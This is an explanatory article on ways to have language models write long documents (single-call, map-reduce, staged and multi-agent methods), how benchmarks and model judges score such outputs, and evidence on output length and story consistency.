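# Writing long documents with language models: one prompt, map-reduce or several agents

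## What are the ways to get a long document from a language model?

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it receives. In single-call writing, it writes a whole report, survey or story in response to one request, using one set of instructions and any sources the user supplies. In staged writing, a developer divides the job among several requests, for example one to plan the document, one for each section and one to edit. In map-reduce, the model summarises each source separately and then works from the summaries. Commercial products mix these methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google sell deep-research systems, which search for sources and write a cited report from them. *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a free version from LangChain, a company that makes software for building on language models.

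Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Google estimates that a token is about four characters for its Gemini models, and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. A convenient estimate within that range is four tokens for every three words. A call is one request to a model, with one input and one output. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can use text from an earlier call only if the software copies that text into the next input.

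Two limits apply to every call. The context window is the most tokens the model can take into account at once, and the output limit is the most it can write. The output limit is usually much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is an exception. It can write up to 1,048,576 tokens in one call, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews. But the input, the model's thinking and the output all share one window of that size.

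### A report from 100 papers, in one call

Suppose a user wants a 12,000-word report in 12 sections, drawn from 100 papers of 8,000 words each. At four tokens for every three words, each paper is about 10,700 tokens, all the papers together are about 1.07 million, and the report is 16,000.

The report fits easily, since 16,000 tokens is an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's output limit, though a model may not write that much when asked. The input limit has room for only 86 of the 100 papers and a few pages of instructions. Counting tokens differently changes this only slightly. At 80 words to 100 tokens, the papers come to 1 million tokens, which is still too many for GPT-6 Astra but would fit in Gemini 4 Argon's window, leaving about 48,000 tokens for instructions, thinking and the report. At 60 words to 100 tokens, they come to 1.33 million and fit in neither.

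The single call receives the instructions and up to 86 papers, and returns the whole report. LangChain's *Summarize Text*, a programming tutorial, calls this method "stuff" because the software strings the documents together in one prompt. The tutorial recommends it for models with larger windows, and gives as examples GPT-4o, with 128,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 200,000. Those windows could hold at most 12 and 18 of the papers, respectively, so anyone writing from a larger collection had to split the reading. Today a user could put 50 papers, or about 530,000 tokens, into one call, and would split the work only in the hope of getting a better document.

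### Map-reduce

The name comes from a system for processing data on large clusters of computers. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, described how programmers at Google wrote two functions and left everything else to a software library:

map(k1, v1) → list(k2, v2)

reduce(k2, list(v2)) → list(v2)

Here k stands for a key and v for a value. Map takes one record, such as a document with its name as the key, and emits a list of intermediate key-value pairs. The library gathers all the values that share a key and passes them to reduce, which merges them. To count the words in a collection of documents, map goes through one document and emits each word with the number 1. Reduce then receives a word and its list of 1s and adds them up. The idea goes back to the map and reduce operations of Lisp, a much older programming language. It appealed to Google because no map call depends on another,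 so the library could spread the calls over thousands of machines and rerun any that failed.

With language models, a prompt takes the place of each function. LangChain's *Map reduce*, a page of documentation for an early version of the company's software, describes a map step that applies the model to each document individually and a reduce step that combines the outputs into one. Between them comes an optional step, collapse, for outputs that are too long to combine in one call. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, set the steps out formally. They cut a long input into pieces x₁ to xₙ, each short enough for the model to handle. Q is the user's question and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed:

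map(xᵢ, Q; θ) → sᵢ

collapse(gⱼ, Q; θ) → cⱼ

reduce({c₁, …, c_K}, Q; θ) → a

Map extracts whatever is relevant to the question from each piece xᵢ. If the results s₁ to sₙ together fit in the window, they go to reduce. If not, the software sorts them into K groups that each fit, and collapse condenses each group gⱼ into one shorter result cⱼ with the same structure as a mapped result. The software repeats this step until all the results fit together, and reduce then produces the answer, a. All three functions include the question, so the model can select for relevance at each step. LangChain's tutorial leaves the question out and uses a map prompt with only an instruction to write "a concise summary", whatever the summary is for.

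For the report, x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the papers and Q is the user's brief. Each of 100 map calls receives one paper and returns a 400-word summary, a twentieth of the original length. The summaries total about 53,000 tokens, which fit easily in a current model's context window, so no collapse step is needed. A single reduce call receives them and writes the whole 16,000-token report, so only the reading is split across calls.

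If the model could handle only 32,000 tokens, the collapse step would be necessary. Two collapse calls might each receive 50 summaries, about 26,700 tokens, and return 3,000 words. The reduce call would then write a 12,000-word report from 6,000 words of notes, or 60 words of notes for each paper.

Map-reduce on text differs from map-reduce in data processing, where partial sums add up to the same total however a program groups them. A summary of summaries can vary with the grouping, and a detail that the map call leaves out is lost to every later call unless the software goes back to the source. LangChain therefore recommends map-reduce when understanding a piece does not depend on what came before it, as in a collection of many short documents. For a novel, it suggests iterative refinement, in which the model works through the text in order and keeps revising one summary. A hundred papers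 mostly resemble the collection of short documents, except where one paper rebuts another. To handle such links and conflicts, Zhou and colleagues add structured notes and confidence scores to the map results.

### Staged writing

Staged writing splits the output as well. One simple arrangement for the report has three stages. First, a planning call receives the brief and the 100 summaries, and returns an outline of 12 headings, each with a note on what the section should cover and a list of the papers it needs. Then each of 12 drafting calls receives the outline and the full text of the papers listed for its section, and returns a section of 1,000 words. If every paper belongs to exactly one section, a drafting call receives eight or nine papers, or about 85,000 to 96,000 tokens. Finally, an editing pass revises the assembled draft.

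| Method | Calls | Each call receives | Each call returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call writing | 1 | Brief and up to 86 papers (917,000 tokens) | Whole report (16,000 tokens) |
| Map-reduce: map | 100 | Brief and one paper (10,700) | One summary (530) |
| Map-reduce: reduce | 1 | Brief and 100 summaries (53,000) | Whole report (16,000) |
| Staged writing: plan | 1 | Brief and 100 summaries (53,000) | Outline with a list of papers for each section |
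| Staged writing: draft | 12 | Outline and 8 or 9 papers (85,000–96,000) | One section (1,300) |
| Staged writing: edit | 1 | Whole draft (16,000) | Revised report (16,000) |

The planning call relies on summaries, so this version of staged writing also needs the 100 map calls, for a total of 114 calls. Its advantage is access to the sources during drafting. The reduce call in map-reduce works from a 400-word summary of each paper, while a drafting call has all 8,000 words of each paper it uses. No call has the full text of all the papers, and the editing pass as described has none of them, so it can smooth a sentence but can't check it against the paper it cites. The developer could supply the papers again, section by section, but this would require more input.

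The outline serves the same purpose as the keys in the 2004 MapReduce system. It assigns each paper a section number, the software groups the papers by number, and one drafting call merges each group. Dean and Ghemawat noted that their users often did not need to combine the output files of the reduce step into one. A report, however, must read as one text, and the twelve drafting calls may define the same term twice or contradict each other unless something in the process prevents it.

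### Agents, and what "multi-agent" leaves open

In the staged process above, the developer sets the steps in advance: one plan, twelve drafts and one edit, whatever the papers contain. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, contrasts workflows of this sort, in which "predefined code paths" direct the calls, with agents, which direct their own steps. An agent receives a task and forms a plan, then repeatedly uses a tool such as web search and adjusts the plan based on the result, until the task is complete or it reaches a stopping condition, such as a pause for human review. An agent writing the report might merge two sections that turn out to rest on the same evidence, or look for a paper that several of the 100 cite but the user did not supply.

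An agent can also give part of its task to a subagent, which has its own context window. Anthropic reports on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that the model could coordinate more than a thousand subagents in the company's testing.

Many systems are part workflow and part agent. LangChain's deep-research system, for example, always goes through the same three phases. It first asks the user for any missing context and condenses the conversation into a brief. In the research phase, a supervisor agent breaks the brief into subtopics and decides how many subagents to start. Each subagent searches in a loop, then makes one last model call to write up its findings with citations. If the supervisor judges the findings insufficient, it starts more subagents. The last phase is a single model call that turns the brief and all the findings into the report.

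People call a system like this multi-agent, but the term is broad. Anthropic uses it for any architecture in which several agents take parts of a task and the system then combines their results. Someone building one to write a long document still has three separate choices to make.

Methods that use several model calls differ in which work they split. LangChain's system splits the reading among subagents but not the writing. An earlier version also had subagents write the sections, but LangChain dropped that because the reports were disjointed. A system can also split only the checking, with one call to write the report and twelve more to compare each section with its papers.

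Methods also differ in whether the parts run in parallel or in order. Zhou and colleagues describe two systems, LongAgent and Chain-of-Agents, that both split the reading of a long text but differ on this point. In LongAgent, member agents process all the pieces in parallel and report to a leader, which groups their answers and picks a representative from each group at random. Chain-of-Agents processes the pieces one after another and passes along a growing summary. Drafting can also be done in parallel or in sequence. Parallel drafting is faster because all twelve drafting calls can start as soon as the outline exists.

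The designer must also decide what text each subagent or drafting call receives. LangChain gives its subagents isolated context windows. When a user asks for a comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety, a subagent working on one company never receives the search results about the other two, and the supervisor receives only the cleaned-up findings. In parallel drafting, the call for section 7 cannot receive sections 1 to 6 because they do not exist yet, so the sections can be coordinated only through the outline. In sequential drafting, the call can receive the earlier sections in full or as notes. Full text is practical here because even the call for section 12 would take in only about 14,700 tokens of earlier sections, next to at least 85,000 tokens of papers.

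Having "agent" in a system's name doesn't always show how much the model decides. Chain-of-Agents, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, leaves the model little to decide because the order of the pieces fixes the order of the steps, which makes it a workflow in Anthropic's terms. In LC-Boost, another system they describe, the model chooses an action for each piece, such as adding new evidence or updating its summary.

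The word also suggests a team of different specialists, when there is often only one model. Zhou and colleagues use the same symbol θ in all three of their functions because the mapper, the collapser and the reducer are one existing model with three prompts. In the LongAgent tests, the leader and its members also all ran on one model, Llama3-70B-Instruct. Developers can assign a different model to each role, and LangChain's system allows this. If they don't, the "editor" has the same training and blind spots as the "writer" whose draft it revises, and any improvement has to come from its instructions, the text in its input or the extra tokens it uses.

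## How is a long generated document scored?

A 12,000-word report has no single correct version to compare it with, and reading it takes most of an hour. Researchers therefore rely on partial measures. They check individual claims and citations, mark the text against a checklist, or ask for an overall judgement of its quality. A language model, called a model judge in this role, does much of this work.

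### Claims and citations

Claim-level scoring splits a text into statements small enough to check one at a time. A judge then compares each statement with a source and decides whether the source supports it.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a report's citations support its statements. It has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge pairs each cited statement with its web address, and merges pairs that take the same fact from the same page. Software fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and effective citations are the average number that pass per report. The two measures can rank systems differently. In the first results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro system averaged 111 effective citations at 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's averaged 31 at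 90%. That is roughly 25 unsupported citations per Gemini report and three or four per Perplexity report.

Both measures ignore statements without a citation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, also check uncited claims that depend on a source cited earlier. For each sentence sᵢ, a model finds the set R(sᵢ) of preceding sentences it depends on, and collects the citations to check:

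V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) ∪ C(sₖ) for every k in R(sᵢ)

C(sᵢ) stands for the sentence's own citations, which may be none. In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes this efficiency to layering different semiconductors and cites nothing, so it inherits the first sentence's source and passes only if that source supports it. A later sentence claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The verification step skips this sentence because it has no source to inherit, so fabricated claims like this one can go undetected.

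A claim that its source supports can still be false. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, notes that the citation check does not establish a source's authority or the truth of every claim. This limitation matters less when the user supplies the sources and wants to know what they contain. Stories usually have no sources, so researchers count contradictions relative to length instead.

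### Checklists

An accurate report can still omit half of what the user needed, so some benchmarks use checklists, or rubrics, to check for omissions. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 rubric items for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. According to Meituan, an item passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference. ResearchRubrics has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts. Some of these criteria have negative weights, so a report can also lose points for what it includes.

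Han and colleagues instead apply the same 101 items to every report, which makes it easier to see where a system is weak across tasks. General items can't specify what a report on a given subject should contain, so experts also wrote guidance for each task. If a checklist only rewards coverage, an extra page can gain points but never lose any, which favours whichever method writes more.

### The DeepResearch Bench quality score

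DeepResearch Bench also has an overall quality score, which several later studies use. For each task, the judge assigns weights to four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It also writes detailed criteria for each dimension. It then reads the report under test, called the target, alongside a reference report and marks both on every criterion. Weighted averages turn the marks into one total for each report, and the score is:

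score = 100 × target / (target + reference)

Suppose the four weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the judge marks out of ten. The target receives 8, 6, 9 and 7, for a weighted total of 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 7.4. The reference receives 7, 7, 8 and 8, which also comes to 7.4. The score is 100 × 7.4 / 14.8 = 50. A score of 50 means the two reports have the same weighted total, even if, as here, their marks differ on every dimension.

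The formula also compresses the scale. Against this reference, a target with perfect marks would score only 57.5. A score of 55 means the target's total is about 22% higher than the reference's. The top system on the official leaderboard of September 14, 2026, which Meituan reproduces, scored 55.99.

The references are reports that Gemini's deep-research system had written by April 2025, so a report that matches them may still fall short of a human expert's. Du and colleagues used references because judges gave uniformly high marks to reports they read in isolation.

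### How well model judges agree with people

Du and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on reports by four systems for 50 of the Chinese tasks, with three experts scoring the reports for each task. The judge agreed with the experts on 71.33% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 68.44%. With a simple scoring prompt, the judge's agreement with the experts fell to 58.89%. The judge's average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' averages, but the simple prompt also reached 0.989, and there were only four systems. Averaging over many tasks can correctly rank systems of clearly different quality even when the judge gets many single comparisons wrong.

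In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges (seven models, one of them with and without extended thinking) on 1,944 tasks from six datasets with human judgements. The tasks covered research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, and the texts averaged 9,250 tokens. Each judge was tested with no help, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. Mean accuracy over the 32 combinations of judge and condition was 0.5639, where guessing between two texts would give 0.5. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 0.6744.

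These averages somewhat understate the judges' accuracy, because Chen and colleagues counted refusals and overlong inputs as errors. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. On reports from DeepResearch Bench, mean accuracy was 0.55 with no help and 0.71 with a rubric, close to what Du and colleagues found. It was 0.58 on creative writing and 0.50 on the insight of medical reviews. The judges included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but none of the newer GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which may do better.

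Agreement is also lower when the reports are close in quality, as they may well be when one model writes both. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question and had at least three experts compare them. Across 5,651 pairs, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. On held-out pairs, GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice about 60% of the time, and a general rubric matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Lv and colleagues also trained a model on the experts' choices to write a rubric for each question, and these rubrics matched the majority choice 65.7% of the time.

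Some published accuracies are much higher. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 91.9% of the time, but the best of three only 60.1% of the time. The correct answers came from other model judges given detailed rubrics, and people then removed cases where they completely disagreed, so the figures partly measure how well models agree with each other.

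### Biases and missed errors

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, lists several biases of model judges, including preferences for longer answers, certain writing styles and systems that resemble the judge. The order of the texts can also affect the verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in creative-writing comparisons, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs, so its preferred text changed with the order. Kimi-K2.6 did this in 10.6% of pairs. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias.

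Length is harder to correct for, because people may also prefer a longer text when it contains more. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a test that separates the judge's preference for length from people's. For each text, the researcher subtracts the average human score from the judge's score, then measures how the difference changes with length. If it grows, the judge favors longer texts more than people do. The paper demonstrates the test on short texts, using simulated scores with this bias built in. The earlier checks, including one of agreement with people, had not detected it.

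DeepResearch Bench provides a little evidence on whether judges favour their own family. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Google's system led OpenAI's by 1.9 points. On the September 2026 leaderboard, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as judge, Google's system led by 2.1. The four original systems also kept their order. I see no sign here that either judge favoured its own company's system, but this is only one comparison, and both judges used Gemini's reference reports.

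Judges can also overrate a response because it looks thorough. One user in Chen and colleagues' data asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general matters, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, the same judge confused two streaming technologies with similar names and gave 8.85 to a report that people scored at 5.37. Han and colleagues wrote their expert guidance to help judges catch such errors and subtle gaps in the logic.

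Even an accurate final score doesn't show where an error arose. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines each step of an agent's work for places where the agent ignored conflicts between sources, made up claims to fill gaps, or drifted from the original request. When a document is written in stages, this kind of analysis can show whether a mistake entered during reading, drafting or editing.

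### Human ratings

Researchers test model judges against human ratings, so the quality of those ratings matters too. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers on long-form generation from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked whether each paper reported 20 details of its human evaluation, such as the instructions to raters and the number of raters. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of these details, but the median was 7. Only 46% of papers reported how well the raters agreed, and none used a statistical calculation to choose the sample size.

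Poor reporting leaves readers unable to judge the ratings, even if the ratings are right. Sample size is one detail readers need. Among papers that reported it, the median was 170 rated samples. If those were 170 independent comparisons between two equally good methods, chance alone would produce a split of 58% to 42% or wider about one time in twenty.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of single-call and staged writing has to use the same model, sources, token budget and output length for both. Otherwise a difference in scores may have nothing to do with how the work was split.

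A comparison of writing processes should use the same model in every role. Comparisons of commercial products don't, because each company combines its own model with its own process. Meituan also compared two processes using only its previous LongCat model. The model scored 47.65 on DeepResearch Bench when one agent searched and then wrote the report directly, and 53.58 in a process with planners, parallel section writers and editors. But Meituan only capped tokens and searches and didn't make both processes use the same amount, so the 5.9-point gain may partly come from using more of them.

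The methods being compared should also use the same sources. In the example of 100 papers, the single call had room for 86, while the staged process read all 100. A fair test would use perhaps 50 papers, which fit in one call. It is harder to keep the sources the same when agents search for their own. Lv and colleagues compared two systems built on the same base model and trained with the same kind of rubric. A simple agent loop scored 45.2, and a workflow with separate search, memory and report steps scored 49.3. But the workflow made 39 tool calls per task, against 8 for the loop, so it may have scored higher because it found more evidence.

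Staged writing also tends to use more tokens. With 50 papers, a single call reads about 535,000 tokens. The staged process from the first section reads each paper twice, so it would read about 1.1 million. To match that total, the single-call method could write two reports and keep the better one.

Length can distort almost every measure. Suppose one method writes 4,000 words and the other 12,000, each with one cited statement per 100 words, and sources support 80% of the statements in both:

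| | 4,000-word report | 12,000-word report |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements | 40 | 120 |
| Effective citations | 32 | 96 |
| Unsupported citations | 8 | 24 |
| Citation accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The second method has three times as many effective citations as the first, but also three times as many errors. Only citation accuracy shows that the two are equally reliable. An overall score can mislead in the same way. If both reports deserve the 7.4 of the earlier example, but the judge adds half a point to the longer one because it seems more thorough, the shorter report scores 50 and the longer one 51.6. That gap is more than five times the 0.30 points by which Meituan's system beat ChatGPT's on the same benchmark.

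To compare quality at equal length, experimenters can ask both methods for the same number of words and check that they get it. They can also match reports afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did when they removed web addresses and kept only groups of reports within 10% of each other in length. But if one method nearly always produces longer reports, few matches will remain, and those may not be typical. If the user asked for 12,000 words and a single call returned 4,000, the shortfall is also a failure and should be reported as a separate measure.

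## How long a text can one call write, and do chapters written separately stay consistent?

A call ends when the model generates a token that marks the end of its answer, or when it reaches the output limit. If a model tends to end its answers after 2,000 words, raising the limit won't make them longer. The limit is only an upper bound, so testing is needed to find out what length a model reliably produces.

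OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each have an output limit of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, which is as long as many novels. Gemini 4 Argon's limit is eight times as high. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash can write 65,536 tokens, or about 49,000 words, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to models. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so an answer that used the whole limit would cost $6.40, whether or not it was usable.

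### Why older models stopped at 2,000 words

In 2024, models that could read more than 100,000 tokens rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (2024) traced this to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Few of these answers were longer than 2,000 words, so the models had little chance to learn to write longer ones.

*LongWriter* fine-tuned models on longer examples so that they could write more in one call. To make the examples, a process called AgentWrite split each long writing task into smaller ones that existing models could handle. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 long texts this way. The fine-tuned models could write more than 10,000 words in one call, and the paper reports no loss of quality.

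AgentWrite thus used staged writing to produce training data for single-call writing. Older comparisons of the two methods may therefore no longer hold. If a staged process won only because the model stopped too early in a single call, its advantage may vanish once developers train the next model on longer texts.

### How much the length varies between runs

A model can also deliver the right length once and miss it the next time. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave models each instruction five times and compared the results. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, has tasks that call for anywhere from 5 to 500 sections, in English and Chinese. Some tasks are free text, such as stories and diaries. Others are structured, such as libraries of Python functions, which software can check by running them. To compare volatility across different lengths, they divided the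 standard deviation of the five lengths by their mean:

variation = standard deviation of length / mean length

The table gives results for a simple English task with 100 sections. The target works out at 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Variation | Mean sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4 |
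| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45 |

Low variation in length does not show that a model can write a long text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied the least because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long answers, wrote the most, but its length varied far more, and a judge gave its stories the lowest quality score of all the models (66.7%, against 93.3% for DeepSeek-R1).

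When models failed, they usually stopped early, sometimes saying they hoped the sections were helpful, or wrote the first few sections and skipped to the last. They failed about half of the tasks with up to 50 sections and all of the longer ones. He and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In normal writing, attention to the instructions peaked at the start of each section. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B's attention to the instructions fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. He and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since limited training data or memory pressure could also contribute.

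GLoBo still uses a single call but adjusts the model's token probabilities as it writes. Once a section reaches its target length, GLoBo makes the next section's heading much more likely. Until the last section, it also blocks the token that ends the answer. With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words, with a variation of 14%. It requires control over the model's token probabilities, so it mainly suits models that people run themselves.

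All the models in the table are from 2024 or early 2025, so their output lengths are weak evidence of how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would write. Testing several runs is still worthwhile, because newer models also miss their length targets. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked two newer models for 10,000-word stories in a single call and accepted any story within 20% of that length. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts met this standard, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

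DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1.9 calls on average to produce an accepted story, and GPT-5.6 Luna needed 1.3. If every DeepSeek attempt had a 21% chance of passing and Wan and Chen had retried until one passed, the average would be almost five. Either the retries passed more often than the first attempts, or some prompts never produced an acceptable story and were left out of the average.

### Five ways to write the same story

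Wan and Chen mainly asked whether stories stay consistent as they grow. They compared five methods at 10,000 words, using 100 English prompts from ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for contradictions in generated stories. They ran each method once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and once with GPT-5.6 Luna. In each run, one model did all the planning and writing, so the methods can be compared on the same model.

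The simplest method, which Wan and Chen call Direct, is a single call that receives only the prompt. Two others, StoryWriter and DOME, are older staged systems. StoryWriter uses several agents to plan events and write them one at a time, with a compressed history of the story so far. DOME writes chapters from a five-act outline and stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. Before each chapter, it retrieves the facts that seem relevant. DOME was so expensive that they ran it on only 20 prompts.

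The remaining two methods, RollSum and NSTAgent, share an outline. The model writes a premise and a list of chapters, each with a title, a description and a target length, and the outline then stays fixed. A 10,000-word story has 10 chapters and a 100,000-word story has 40. Both methods write the chapters in order without putting the text of earlier chapters in the prompt. They differ mainly in how they pass information from one chapter to the next.

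RollSum uses a rolling summary. The model writes the first chapter, and a separate call summarises it. The model writes the next chapter from the prompt, the outline and the summary, and another call rewrites the summary to take in the new chapter. With p for the prompt, O for the outline, cₜ for chapter t and mₜ for the summary after it:

cₜ = write(p, O, mₜ₋₁)

mₜ = summarise(p, mₜ₋₁, cₜ)

By the time the model writes chapter 40, a fact from chapter 1 has passed through 39 versions of the summary, and the model could have dropped or altered it in any of them.

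NSTAgent replaces the summary with a structured record, which Wan and Chen call the narrative state. C holds an entry for each character, with the character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. P lists past events that the outline does not mention but that may matter later. F lists future requirements, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation. After each chapter the model submits its changes, and the software applies them:

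Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, with each new character entry replacing the old one

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ ∪ {new events}

Fₜ = (Fₜ₋₁ ∪ {new requirements}) \ {resolved requirements}

The symbol ∪ adds entries and \ removes them. A clue that is planted in chapter 3 and resolved in chapter 9 stays in F for the chapters in between and then disappears. The software keeps every entry that the model did not change exactly as it was, whereas rewriting a summary could alter any of them.

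NSTAgent also gives the model tools for looking back. For each chapter, the model can read up to three earlier chapters in full, run up to five searches and correct up to three passages. Both NSTAgent and RollSum reject any chapter more than 20% over or under its target length, so neither needs a single call to write a very long text.

### Counting contradictions in a very long story

ConStory-Bench uses a model judge to list contradictions in five categories, such as characters, factual details and timeline, with a quotation for each. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The main measure is error density, where E is the number of contradictions and W the number of words:

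error density = E / (W / 10,000)

A 12,000-word story with nine reported contradictions has an error density of 7.5 per 10,000 words. A more cautious version of this measure counts each of 19 types of error at most once per story.

Dividing the number of errors by length gives a fair comparison only if the judge finds the same share of errors in long and short texts. Wan and Chen checked this on complete stories written by an earlier version of their agent. The judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Errors per 10,000 words fell from 1.78 in the shortest stories to 0.91 in the longest, more likely because the judge can't list every contradiction in a whole novel than because the longest stories are the most consistent.

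They therefore kept the judged part at about 10,000 words for every story length. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages is in the last few chapters. For a 100,000-word story, those are the last four of 40 chapters. The judge would report a character whose eyes are brown in the first chapter and green in the final one, but not a contradiction between chapters 2 and 5. It still counts abandoned plot lines across the whole story, but leaving them out does not change which method does better.

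The judge could still miss errors because it has to keep track of so much text. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, some of them about 100,000 words apart, and the judge reported every pair. A weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. The inserted contradictions were obvious, though, and subtle errors may be harder to find. The judge also reported a quarter of the 24 inserted pairs that did not conflict as the type of contradiction being tested, and it listed each real contradiction under about four types on average. An error density of 9 therefore doesn't mean nine separate mistakes, and the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for counting errors.

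Wan and Chen scored only complete stories of acceptable length. This makes the consistency scores easier to compare, but a single call's scores are not lowered by attempts that came out too long or too short. A user who needs 10,000 words has to consider the 21% and 74% pass rates alongside the scores below.

### Results at 10,000 words

The table gives error density, where lower is better, and writing quality on a scale of 1 to 10. The same judge scored quality by marking each story against five criteria written for its prompt.

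| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: errors | Quality | GPT-5.6 Luna: errors | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call (Direct) | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| DOME (20 prompts) | 16.8 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Rolling summary (RollSum) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Tracked state (NSTAgent) | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the single call produced fewer contradictions and better writing than either of the older staged systems. Its score was almost the same as that of RollSum, the rolling-summary system, although RollSum used an outline and about 20 times as many calls. Splitting a story into chapters did not by itself make it more consistent. NSTAgent made about 30% fewer errors per 10,000 words than the single call or RollSum, and both differences were statistically significant.

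The ranking partly changes with GPT-5.6 Luna. RollSum has the lowest error density, though not significantly lower than NSTAgent's. StoryWriter is slightly more consistent than the single call but scores lower on quality. NSTAgent's error density is significantly lower than the single call's, by 1.3 points, but its quality is no better.

Even that gap may be partly due to length. With GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent's stories averaged 11,155 words and the single call's 9,721. Multiplying error density by average length gives about 7.6 reported contradictions per story for NSTAgent and 7.7 for the single call. If the judge's count levels off somewhat beyond 10,000 words, as it does in much longer texts, dividing by length favours the longer stories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same calculation gives 7.3 for NSTAgent and 8.7 for the single call, so NSTAgent still has fewer contradictions without the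 adjustment for length, which is the comparison least favourable to it.

The choice of model also matters, and NSTAgent's process did not make up for a weaker model. Wan and Chen ran it on Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, for 20 of the prompts. The error density was 15.6 and the quality score 4.8, both far worse than a single call to either of the larger models. Training the small model on the chapter-writing task lowered the error density to 12.1.

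### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared only RollSum and NSTAgent for texts longer than 10,000 words. They used all 100 prompts for lengths up to 50,000 words and 50 prompts for 100,000 words.

| Target length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: RollSum | NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna: RollSum | NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
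| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

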